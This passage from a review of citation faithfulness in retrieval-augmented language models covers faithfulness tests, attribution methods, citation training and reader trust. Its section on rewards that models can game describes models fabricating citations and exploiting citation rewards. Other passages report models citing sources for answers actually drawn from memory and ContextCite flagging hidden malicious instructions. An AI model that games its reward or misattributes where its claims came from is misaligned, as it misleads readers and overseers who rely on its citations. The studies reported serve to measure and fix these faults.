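| A relevant document that the first answer did not cite | 57% |
| A document that the first answer cited for something else | 55% |

A bare phrase is not evidence, yet the model often cited it. Matching words can't be the whole explanation, because random documents received far fewer citations. Cohere's procedure may explain much of the difference, since the model first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite. It probably excluded many of the random ones before placing any citations.

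The abstract of the 2025 version claims that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". This overstates the result, because 57% is how often the model cited a document that the researchers had altered to attract a citation. They did not measure how many of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful.

The test also doesn't show that the model answered from memory. The model could have found the answer in the right document and then placed the citation by matching words. It could also have cited both documents, since Command R+ sometimes gives several citations for one phrase. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the test further assumes the added phrase doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. Checking this assumption would require examining the model's internal states.

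Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, and added a control without the planted words. Their prompt required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original citation. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about him. After the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

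The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage, after subtracting the rate without planted words.

| Question set | Retrieved passage that the answer had not cited | Passage from an unrelated question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 2.1% |

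Wallat and colleagues also used Natural Questions but reported 57%, about four times Khan and Bhuyan's 14.0%. The different model, the one-citation rule and the scoring are more likely causes of the gap than the control. Wallat and colleagues apparently counted only answers that repeated the planted phrase, whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted all answers. The control made no difference because removing the planted words from a passage the answer had not cited restores the original prompt, and the model repeats its original answer, so there was nothing to subtract.

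The control mattered much more for passages that the answer had already cited for something else. Without planting, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer in 100% of cases, because the researchers had chosen passages that the answer cited. The rate of 79% to 90% after planting is therefore not evidence of a severe fault. When the researchers counted only citations for the planted claim, the rate was 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues describe counting in this stricter way, so their 55% probably doesn't have the same flaw.

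Khan and Bhuyan also mention a more charitable reading. They instructed the model to answer from the passages, and after planting, the cited passage does contain the claim's words. This only weakly defends the Batman citation, because the planted sentence breaks off before naming the role.

Rewarding a model for correct answers did not clearly make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. None was measurably better than the original model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on RAGTruth, but the test could have missed a change of less than about 7 points. The reward did not depend on the citation, so citing the wrong passage did not reduce it.

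### Changing a fact in the documents

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's answer came from the passages it was given or from its memory. They found a number, often a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and their titles, and asked the question again. If the model gives the false number, it used the passages. If it repeats the original, it must have used its memory, because the original is no longer in the prompt.

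Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967 when the altered passages gave that year for the first iPhone. But when they gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire, it kept its original answer of 1037 and cited two passages that no longer contained that year.

The researchers asked each of six models 800 questions. The table excludes answers that contained no number the researchers could change, as well as cases in which the model gave neither number or gave both without a clear preference.

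| Model | Cases | Answered from memory | Of those, with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models were about as likely to attach a citation to a remembered number as to one from the passages, so a citation is almost no help in telling which kind a number is. Within the Qwen family, the rate tended to rise with size, but the largest model has only 14 billion parameters, and the trend may not continue to the leading commercial models.

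The rates also depend on how implausible the false number is. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 8.5% when the researchers moved a date by 2 to 5 years, 13.3% for 18 to 40 years and 17.6% for 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the smallest change gives the fairest estimate. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B with this change was 4.6%. Abbas and colleagues did not test the other four models with it.

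An earlier version of the test did not change the passage titles. If a passage was still titled "2016 Summer Olympics", a model could find the true year in the title even though the text below gave 2029. Changing the titles too, and excluding questions that contained the number, cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. Other tests that replace facts in documents could easily have the same flaw.

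About a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's records contained a third kind of response, which gave the number in the passages but included a warning that it looked wrong. One dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, as the passages did, with a note that the dates seemed unusually high. The table counts these responses as following the passages. A reader would probably find them more useful than either number alone.

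The test can miss a passage's effect on the answer or overstate the model's need for the passage. A model might process the altered passage and answer from memory because the passage is implausible, in which case the passage did affect the answer. A model that follows an altered passage may also not have needed the original, because when memory and the document agree, either could have been enough to produce the answer.

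### Removing parts of the documents

Another way to look for influence is to delete text and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that the choice of model affects which sources caused a sentence, but not which sources support it. That paper looks for causes in the training data, while *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) looks for them in the documents supplied with the question.

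ContextCite works in four steps:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Delete a random selection, giving each sentence an even chance of staying.
3. Calculate the probability *p* that the model would write the original statement from the sentences that remain.
4. Repeat with other selections, then fit an equation that predicts *p* from which sentences were present.

The equation is

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

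where *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if it was not, *b* is a constant, and the weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's score. The left side converts a probability into a number of any size, which suits an equation of this kind.

Random deletion can find influences that deleting one sentence at a time would miss. Suppose one sentence in the ferry's annual report and one in a press release both give the 2025 passenger total. The model writes that total with probability 0.9 if it has either sentence and 0.1 if it has neither. Deleting either one alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so neither appears to have any influence. Random deletion sometimes removes both, and the probability then falls to 0.1.

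Random deletion sometimes removes both the report and the press release. On the converted scale, 0.9 becomes about 2.2 and 0.1 becomes about −2.2. The average is 2.2 when the report is present and (2.2 − 2.2) ÷ 2 = 0 when it is absent, so the report gets a weight of 2.2. The press release gets the same weight.

ContextCite requires extra runs of the model. In an example with 98 sentences, it used 32 extra runs, while deleting the sentences one at a time would require 98. So few runs can be enough because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that the fitting method uses this by favouring equations in which most weights are zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested between 32 and 256 runs, and more runs sometimes improved the scores. Outsiders can't use the method on most closed commercial models because the providers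 don't release the necessary probabilities.

Causal scores can expose errors that a search for supporting text would miss. If a model misreads a sentence, no source supports its claim, but ContextCite can still identify the sentence the model misread. ContextCite also ranked hidden malicious instructions in a document as the most influential text in more than 95% of tests.

Deleting source text cannot remove what the model learned in training. If the model has already learned that Berlin is the capital, it will probably give the same answer without the document. A low score could then mean either that the model did not use the document or that it used the document but did not need it. The test in *ProvenAI*, which removes whole documents, has the same limitation.

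### Spotting remembered answers

Abbas and colleagues used their labelled cases to test ten ways of identifying remembered answers without altering any documents. They scored each method by the probability that it would rate a random remembered claim as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. In a separate run on Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite scored 0.507, while guessing would score 0.5.

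One of the best signals was how much the model's certainty about the disputed number changed when the researchers supplied the passages. If the model is already sure of 1037 without the passages, adding them changes its certainty little. This signal's score averaged 0.79 across the six models, and it needs only two runs per claim. But in these tests the researchers already knew which number to examine. When the method had to search the whole answer for suspicious numbers, its score for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

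Even 0.79 doesn't make a good warning system when few claims come from memory. At best, 45% of the flagged claims really did. If missing a remembered claim is *c* times as harmful as flagging a sound one, flagging helps only if

share of flags that are correct > 1 ÷ (1 + *c*)

With equal harms, the threshold is 50%, and no model reached it. With *c* = 3, the threshold is 25%, and flagging reduced the total harm by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B but by at most about 7% for each of the other five models. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the detector is not accurate enough to act on. That is fair for those five, but a developer who considers missed cases much worse than false alarms might still use it with Qwen2.5-14B.

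The signal measures what the model can answer from memory, not what it used to answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages for 220 claims. When given altered passages, it gave the passages' number for 191 of these claims and the number from memory for 29. Of the 205 claims for which it could not produce the number without passages, it answered 6 from memory.

Entailment classifiers scored no better than guessing. Abbas and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory chooses a source that agrees with its answer. Their argument is sound for ordinary documents, but their experiment doesn't demonstrate it. When they checked only the cited passages, the classifier had the altered text, and none of the 35 passages cited for remembered numbers contained the number in the claim. A good verifier should have detected this, so the result looks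 more like another case of classifiers failing to detect mismatched numbers.

### Inside the model

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Ian van Dort and Maria Heuss examined the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and gave it either a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") or an irrelevant sentence of similar form. In the prompt, they told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

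They then used activation patching. A model computes intermediate numbers, called activations, for each word at each layer. The researchers copied some activations from one run into the other and let that run continue. If activations from the relevant run make the model more likely to cite in the irrelevant run, those activations must carry information that affects citing.

Changing the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or prevent the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The researchers infer that the model marks a name in the question if the document also contains it, and that this mark later makes a citation more likely.

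The activations at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among those that most influenced whether the model cited the document. One would expect them to be decisive if citing depended on having taken the answer from the document. The researchers conclude that a process that runs alongside answering and relies on shallow cues may determine whether the model cites.

The design may exaggerate the importance of matching names. The irrelevant sentences had the same structure as the relevant ones but different subjects, so the names were the main sign of relevance. A harder test would supply a document that discusses Uganda without giving its capital. The researchers also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not check how far the two processes overlap. The Batman citation suggests that matching words can mislead a model in practice, but it came from a different model.

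The researchers amplified the same parts of the model and tested it on 6,808 HotpotQA questions to see whether those parts also matter with several documents. The share of responses that cited all the required documents and no others rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, so nearly 98% still failed. Some failed only because of formatting, such as writing "from Document 1" without a citation marker. The amplified parts do affect citing, but making a model more inclined to cite appears to do little to help it identify every document an answer needs.

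A model may also use its memory and the documents together. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) studied long reports that two Llama models wrote from up to 15 documents each. The researchers compared activity in attention, which brings in information from the text, and in the feed-forward layers, which hold much of what a model learned in training. The feed-forward layers were more active when the model wrote correct citations than incorrect ones.

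Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model may be confirming the document against its own knowledge. This is only one interpretation, because the strength of a layer's activity measures remembering only indirectly. "Correct" here means only that the source supported the claim. Still, the finding gives reason to doubt that every claim comes from memory alone or a document alone.

### Whether support is enough

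One reason to ignore whether a source shaped the answer is that the evidence is equally strong either way. A reader who opens document 1 still finds that Berlin is the capital of Germany. People also cite this way, and a historian who remembers a date and then looks up a reference for it has not misled anyone. Finally, a reader can check whether a source supports a claim, while even researchers with full access to a model struggle to establish what caused a particular sentence.

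The opposing argument is that a model's memory will not always match the documents it is given. Suppose a tax rate changed last month and an accountant gives a model the new rules. A model that relies on memory may state the old rate and cite the new rules, much as Qwen2.5-7B did with the Seljuk Empire. Before the change, its citations would have passed every support check, so a developer who tested it only on facts it already knew would have had no warning.

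This argument is strong for systems but weaker for individual citations. The old rate doesn't appear in the new rules, so anyone who checks the citation will find the error. Once a reader has confirmed that a source supports a claim, knowing that the source also caused the claim adds very little. Causal faithfulness matters mainly for claims nobody checks, because it affects whether a system's good record on some documents is likely to continue on others.

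Wallat and colleagues discuss legal and medical documents that are too complex for many readers to check. Those readers may have to judge an answer by the credibility of its source. But a respected guideline's reputation is a reason to believe a claim only if the guideline supports it. If it does, its reputation counts even when the model remembered the claim from somewhere else and cited the guideline because the words matched. Having someone check that the source supports the claim is therefore at least as important to these readers as a guarantee that the source shaped the answer.

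Selective citation is a harder problem for the view that a citation only needs to support the claim. A model biased towards one figure can cite the only document that agrees with it and leave out four that contradict it, and a reader who checks the cited document will find that it supports the answer. Requiring causal faithfulness wouldn't solve this either, since the model might have taken the figure from that document and ignored the rest.

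Nor does causal faithfulness make an answer true. The 1967 iPhone came straight from the cited passages and was 40 years too early.

Relying on memory is probably most dangerous when a document revises something widely published, such as a medical guideline or a tax rate, because the model likely learned the old version. The risk should be lower with private documents such as the ferry's, where the model has little to remember, although it can still invent a figure. Developers can test for this before release by changing some values in the documents and their titles and asking the same questions again. This takes one extra answer per question and, unlike ContextCite, doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

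## Methods that make citations more accurate

Developers can make citations more accurate by changing the prompt, having the model choose its evidence before writing, training the model differently, or repairing the finished answer. Most studies of these methods measure whether the cited sources support the answer, but don't test whether the model relied on those sources to write it (causal faithfulness). Changing the values in a document can reveal that a model ignores its sources.

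### Asking for citations in the prompt

The simplest method is to give the model numbered sources, tell it to cite them after each claim, and perhaps show it one or two worked examples. The model writes the answer and its citations in one run.

*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on long documents, giving each model one worked example, and the results depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o's citations had an F1 score of 65.6, compared with 19.7 for Llama-3.1-8B's. The open models often broke the required format or found no evidence for a statement. GPT-4o's citations averaged 220 tokens, or about six sentences, which is a lot for a reader to search.

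Citing can also make the answer itself worse. GPT-4o's correctness score fell from 78.2 without citations to 69.4 with them, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 60.2 to 52.1, while Claude 3 Sonnet's hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues attribute these drops to the difference between this task and the models' earlier training. The drops may be smaller now. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B cited far better than Llama-2-7B when given the same two examples (an F1 of 66.1 against 24.8 on a set of ambiguous questions), and they suggest that developers had begun to train newer models to cite.

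Asking a model for citations without supplying sources encourages it to fabricate them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. Some were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and others had further training to follow instructions and please users. Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the models with further training than in the base models. Asking for a longer answer had a clearly smaller effect.

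### Selecting the evidence first

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, have the model choose its evidence before it writes:

1. The model copies relevant passages from the documents. Software discards any passage that it can't find there.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence it plans to write.
3. The model writes one sentence at a time from the next group, and that group becomes the sentence's citation.

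This order would probably prevent two of the errors in the ferry answer. The model would select the 78% figure together with its source, so it would be unlikely to attribute the figure to the annual report. It would also find no passage about cost, so it would be unlikely to plan a sentence about it.

Slobodkin and colleagues tested the method with Gemini and compared it with prompting a model to cite whole documents. In a shorter version of the method, the model planned and wrote in the same step.

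| | Prompted citations | Evidence first | Evidence first, shorter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering: sentences supported | 49.8% | 78.7% | 89.3% |
| Question answering: cited text per sentence | 2,153 tokens | 65 tokens | 48 tokens |
| Summaries: sentences supported | 88.7% | 79.5% | 72.8% |
| Summaries: cited text per sentence | 844 tokens | 93 tokens | 75 tokens |

Some of the gain in question answering comes from citing every sentence. The prompted model left 26.9% of its sentences uncited. If the scoring counted those as failures, about 68% of its sentences with citations had support (49.8 ÷ 73.1).

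The lower figures for summaries may not mean that the summaries were less accurate. The prompted model had an easier test, because a whole document is more likely to support a sentence than a passage a ninth as long is.

The method doesn't ensure that the model writes only from the chosen passages. The prompt at the writing step includes the documents with those passages marked, so the model can still use the surrounding text or its memory. Omissions are also hard to repair. If the model misses the complaint about late boats in step 1, no later step checks for it.

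### Attaching citations after writing

Another approach is to write a draft without citations, then search for a passage that matches each statement and attach it as a citation. This can supply the missing citation for the statement about late boats, but it leaves the invented £400,000 figure in the text.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared adding citations while writing an answer with adding them afterward. Seven of the eight methods used Llama-3.1-8B. In the table, "correctness" is citation F1, measured against a list of correct sources, and "coverage" is supposed to be the share of those sources that appear in the answer. FEVER is a set of claims for fact verification.

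| Test and method | When it cites | Correctness | Coverage | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE, plain retrieval | During | 32% | 34% | 6.5 |
| ALCE, plain retrieval | After | 34% | 62% | 9.1 |
| ALCE, advanced | During | 21% | 37% | 17.2 |
| ALCE, advanced | After | 42% | 75% | 6.1 |
| FEVER, plain retrieval | During | 77% | 70% | 3.0 |
| FEVER, plain retrieval | After | 67% | 75% | 2.8 |
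| FEVER, advanced | During | 94% | 27% | 3.4 |
| FEVER, advanced | After | 77% | 74% | 2.4 |

(The paper's text gives 75% for the last correctness figure, but its results table gives 76.6%.)

Saxena and colleagues recommend citing after writing for most high-stakes uses and citing during writing where precision matters most. The comparison between advanced methods is weak evidence for this because the methods differ in more than timing. The one that cites afterwards searches repeatedly and verifies its citations, while the other reasons step by step as it writes. Plain retrieval allows a fairer comparison, in which correctness was nearly equal on ALCE and 10 points higher on FEVER when citing during writing. Citing afterwards had a more consistent advantage in coverage, which was higher in all eight comparisons that used retrieval or an advanced method.

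Two results make the paper's exact figures hard to trust. The paper defines coverage and recall in almost the same way, yet the advanced method that cited during writing had 88% recall and 27% coverage on FEVER. The best correctness on ALCE, 88%, came from a model that added citations after writing and used no retrieval. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that retrieval matters most, and the paper doesn't explain the contradiction.

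Two specialists from a university library also checked 100 answers for each method and dataset. They recorded "citation hallucination" in 37% of cases when the model added citations after writing and 41% when it cited while writing. That label covers both invented citations and real sources outside the reference collection, and the averages include methods without retrieval. The share of invented citations is therefore unknown and probably lower.

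These percentages probably don't apply to current models, because Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024 and larger ones cite much better as they write. The advantage of citing afterwards may also shrink. When Qian and colleagues removed a model's own citations and attached new ones by matching words, the new citations were better only for a model that had cited badly, and they were worse for Llama-3-8B. But word matching is a crude method, and a strong model adding citations in a second pass might do better.

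Citations added after an answer is written don't show how the model produced it, even if the sources support it, so a higher support score doesn't mean that the model relies less on its memory. Using the draft to search for sources also favours documents that agree with it. If the draft puts the ferry's passenger count at 1.2 million, the search may find the annual report with that figure and miss a survey that gives 1.1 million.

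### Training on cited examples

A model can also learn to cite from examples. People rarely have time to write thousands of them, so Zhang and colleagues had language models produce 44,600:

1. A model reads a long text and writes a question and an answer.
2. Software uses the answer to retrieve 128-token chunks of the text, and the model adds citations to these chunks.
3. The model narrows each citation to the sentences that support the statement.
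4. Software discards examples with too few citations.

The model trained on these examples, LongCite-8B, reached an F1 of 72.0, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o, and its citations were less than half as long as GPT-4o's. Its answers scored 71.7 for correctness, compared with 67.6 for a model trained on the same questions and answers without citations. GPT-4o still gave better answers when it didn't have to cite.

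The trained model cites as it writes, but in its training examples another model had added the citations after the text was written. Those examples teach it which source sentences support a statement, but not to base the statement on those sentences.

Training on one kind of question may not help with another. Qian and colleagues trained six open models on WebGLM-QA, a set of web questions. Llama-3-8B's citation F1 rose from 72.9 to 81.5 on new questions from that set but fell from 66.1 to 55.7 on the ambiguous questions. The citations in the training answers were also flawed, with 73.8% recall and 69.5% precision.

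### Rewarding citations that the statement depends on

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) uses the model's own probabilities instead of labelled examples. Like ContextCite, it deletes text and measures the effect. A citation is good if deleting the cited text makes the model less likely to produce the statement, and the cited text alone is enough to keep the statement likely.

Let *C* be all the supplied text, *E* the cited sentences and *r* the statement. The two conditions become

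drop = log *p*(*r* | *C*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

hold = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C*)

Adding them cancels the probability given the full text:

reward = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

Suppose the model assigns "78% of those surveyed were satisfied" a probability of 0.8 when it has the passenger survey and 0.02 when it doesn't. The reward for citing the survey is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.02) ≈ 3.7. The reward for citing the annual report is −3.7, because the statement is unlikely given the report alone, and deleting the report doesn't change the statement's probability.

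Chuang and colleagues first used the reward to choose among ten candidate citations for each statement, without changing the wording. They then trained the model to prefer the chosen citations to its original ones, using about 2,000 questions. They started with LongCite-8B, which scored slightly higher in their run than in the original paper.

| Version | Citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
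| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Best of ten candidates | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| Trained on the preferred citations | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| Trained, then best of ten | 79.1 | 94.7 |

The reward shares ContextCite's weakness with facts that the model already knows. If "Berlin" has a probability of 0.95 with the document and 0.90 without it, a good citation gets a reward of only 0.05. If two sources are duplicates, such as the ferry's annual report and the press release, citing only one gets about zero because the other still supports the statement, while citing both gets much more.

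Citing the full text would score very well, since it supports the statement and deleting it leaves no support. Chuang and colleagues therefore excluded candidate citations longer than 384 tokens unless they were a single sentence. For training, they also added random nearby sentences to the original citations when these were shorter than the preferred ones, so that length no longer indicated which citation was better. Without this step, the model learned to cite more text, and its F1 on questions combining several documents fell to 60.5, below the 64.1 it had before training. Training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 also made citations almost twice as long and lowered F1 from 71.5 to 64.4.

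This reward comes closer than most to measuring causal faithfulness, because it checks whether the text changes what the model would write. But the evaluation measured only citation support, so it is unclear whether the trained model relies on its sources more than before.

### Rewards that models can game

Reinforcement learning trains a model to do whatever earns reward, including behaviour rewarded by mistake. Leung and colleagues trace citation rewards back to WebGPT, an early web-browsing model that learned from people's preferences between cited answers. Later systems used a model to judge whether each quotation supported its claim.

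Newer designs break the reward into parts. Qian and colleagues describe one such design, *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024), which aims to make citations both supportive and relevant. *DR Tulu* (2025) rewards the share of cited identifiers that exist, along with recall and precision scores from a language-model judge. An uncited claim gets full recall if the judge classifies it as needing no citation. This avoids penalizing harmless introductions, but it creates an incentive for the model to make unsupported claims sound like common knowledge.

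A reward based only on surface features of citations can favour invented references. Naboulsi trained a scorer on such features alone, with no information about whether the sources existed. It gave the higher score to the instruction-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations. This shows how such a reward could encourage fabrication, but it doesn't show that one caused the fabrication in these models. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive for it was strongest, but it did not, and the models may simply have been following the request for citations.

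The quality of the judge also matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges as sources of reward on medical and scientific tasks. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time. The model trained with the weaker judge peaked at a score of 0.293 after 200 steps, while the one trained with the stronger judge reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. These tasks didn't test citations, but the risk should be similar, because a model can learn to produce more of the citations that its judge wrongly accepts. A few such errors do limited harm when the judge is only used to measure a model.

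In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps before training began. They took recorded answers from search agents, changed one thing at a time and recalculated an existing reward. Deleting the searches or citing a non-existent identifier always lowered the reward, but replacing a citation with a real passage that the agent had never retrieved sometimes did not. The reward did not fall for 4.3% of questions with the first substitute they tried, and for 6.7% with the best of eight.

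A heavier penalty for citing unretrieved passages stopped every such attempt on 593 questions. With no successes in *n* questions, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) = 1 − 0.05^(1/593) ≈ 0.5%

Adding more penalties made the reward easier to game again, because a swap could remove one penalty while incurring another. With the added penalties, 3.4% of the swaps succeeded.

Liu and colleagues then trained one model with the old reward and one with the new. Citation precision was 2.0 points higher with the new reward. However, the behaviour the new reward penalised appeared in only 18 of 58,368 training attempts, so the gain could be a chance difference between the two training runs.

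*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents rewarded only for correct formatting and correct answers learn to call search tools without using what they find. Its method has the agent state after each search whether the results helped and, if so, which ones. Software then replaces the cited text with something irrelevant. If the agent's confidence that the results helped falls from 0.9 to 0.2, for example, the agent earns a reward of 0.7, the size of the drop.

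On HotpotQA, a judge gave the agent's answers a score of 67.2, compared with 61.7 for an agent with the same tools and a simpler reward. Ma and colleagues did not report citation accuracy. The swap tests the agent's assessment of the evidence rather than its answer, so an agent could learn to identify irrelevant text and still answer from memory.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) uses no judge. A 4-billion-parameter model reads a passage from a published paper and gets a reward only if it finds the work the author cited there. The model therefore can't gain reward by fooling a judge, but it gets nothing for finding an equally good source, and the author's citation counts as correct even if it was a poor choice.

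### Correcting finished citations

A separate program can repair citations from any model. Qian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read a statement and its sources and return only the identifiers of the sources it should cite. The model can't alter the statement's wording, and it needs little compute because its output is short. On the ambiguous questions, it raised F1 from 55.7 to 71.1 for a Llama-3-8B that had been trained to cite but generalised badly. It added only 0.7 points for the version without citation training.

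The same entailment classifier labelled the training data and scored the results, so some of the gain could reflect that classifier's biases. Qian and colleagues also scored two models with GPT-3.5 instead and still found an improvement.

Goo and colleagues built a guard that also deals with claims no source supports. For each cited sentence, it does the following:

1. A small verifier scores how likely the cited passage is to support the claim.
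2. If the score is too low, a standard word-matching search proposes another supplied passage.
3. If the verifier accepts that passage, the guard moves the citation to it. Otherwise it keeps the sentence and marks the citation as unverified.

In the ferry answer, the guard should move the citation for the 78% figure from the annual report to the survey and mark the £400,000 figure as unverified. It would skip the sentence about late boats because it has no citation to check.

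On 1,375 research questions with a known supporting passage, the word-matching search ranked that passage first 69% of the time, compared with 3% for a random choice. Gemma-4-26B did so 76% of the time but costs more to run. In real answers, moving the citation helped less often because most flagged claims had no support in any supplied passage.

The guard's error guarantee comes from a method called split conformal prediction. It starts with *n* citations that people have labelled unsupported, sorted by the verifier's score from lowest to highest. To catch a share 1 − α of unsupported citations, the guard flags everything at or below the *k*th score, where

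*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 labelled citations and a target of 90%, *k* is 90. If a new unsupported citation resembles the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs. The guard catches it if it falls in the lowest 90, so the chance of catching it is at least 90%. This holds even if the verifier is poor, although a poor verifier will also flag many good citations.

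At the 90% setting, the guard flagged 3.3% of citations from OpenScholar and 6.1% from PaperQA2, few enough for a person to review. But the labelled examples were easy, because the wrong passage often had little to do with the claim. On 71 harder cases, where the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim, the same threshold caught only 37%. Raising it enough to catch 90% of these would have flagged about 46% of the deployed citations.

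The guarantee is mathematically sound, but a developer can rely on it only after labelling mistakes from the system they want to check. Goo and colleagues recommend at least 200 labelled citations. The guarantee also covers only the first check. If the guard catches a bad citation but the verifier wrongly accepts the replacement, the answer still contains a bad citation, now to a different source.

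### What each method fixes and costs

Software that supplies titles from a list already prevents most invented ones, so the table covers the errors that remain.

| Method | Wrong source | Unsupported claim | Missing citation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Depends on the model | Discourages it | Discourages it | May make answers less accurate |
| Evidence first | Usually prevents it | Makes it less likely | Nearly always prevents it | Several model runs, often one per sentence |
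| Citing after writing | Can still choose badly | Leaves it in the text | Can add one | A second pass, and no evidence of how the answer arose |
| Training on examples | Makes it less likely | Little direct evidence | Makes it less likely | Thousands of examples, and uneven results on new tasks |
| SelfCite's reward | Makes it less likely | Leaves it in the text | Can add one | Access to probabilities, and two calculations per candidate |
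| Goo and colleagues' guard | Moves the citation if it finds support | Marks it | Ignores it | Labelled mistakes and human review |

Several of these methods can be combined. Evidence-first writing followed by the guard would cover all three errors, since nearly every sentence would have a citation for the guard to check. For a short answer about a ferry, preventing the errors may not be worth the extra runs. The runs are easier to justify for a long medical or legal report, where a person would otherwise have to check every citation by hand.

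## What citations do for readers

Experiments suggest that readers often don't check citations, or miss errors when they do, but still trust an answer more when it has citations.

### Trust without checking

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. They randomly assigned each participant to see zero, one or five citations. Among those who saw citations, some got web pages that a search engine found for the finished answer, and others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

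People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations earned no more trust than one. According to the abstract, even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones did. The main text offers little evidence that random citations increased trust. It directly compares random citations with none only for answers whose citations people had checked, and there the average ratings, 7.55 and 7.73, did not differ significantly.

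*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence. Li and Aral showed 4,927 US adults text from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding reference links raised trust and willingness to share the answer, and invented or broken links had the same effect as valid ones. When each topic was analyzed separately, the increase was significant for only three of the nine. Li and Aral's invalid links may have looked more plausible than Ding and colleagues' random ones, which came from unrelated questions.

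In Ding and colleagues' experiment, a citation appeared as a number, and hovering the mouse over it revealed the web address. The researchers counted a hover as a check. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked.

Participants decided for themselves when to check, so the result doesn't show that checking lowered their trust. Someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look at its sources, so the doubt may have come first. Ding and colleagues predicted the result because their theory treats checking as a sign of low trust. An irrelevant address could also have lowered trust, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Researchers could separate them by telling a randomly chosen group to open the citations.

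Li and Aral, by contrast, found that people with more trust in the AI answers clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results, so a click is not a reliable sign of doubt.

### How often people open the sources

*Google users are less likely to click on links* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports on 900 US adults who let researchers record their web browsing in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. On results pages with a summary, people clicked a source cited in it in 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

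The 1% is approximate. Pew counted only the first three sources in each summary, and it collected the summaries in April, by which time some may have changed. If a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the summary, which pushes the rate up. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later analyzed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. After controlling for search wording and differences between people, they found that people still clicked fewer results on pages with summaries, but they don't claim that the summaries caused this.

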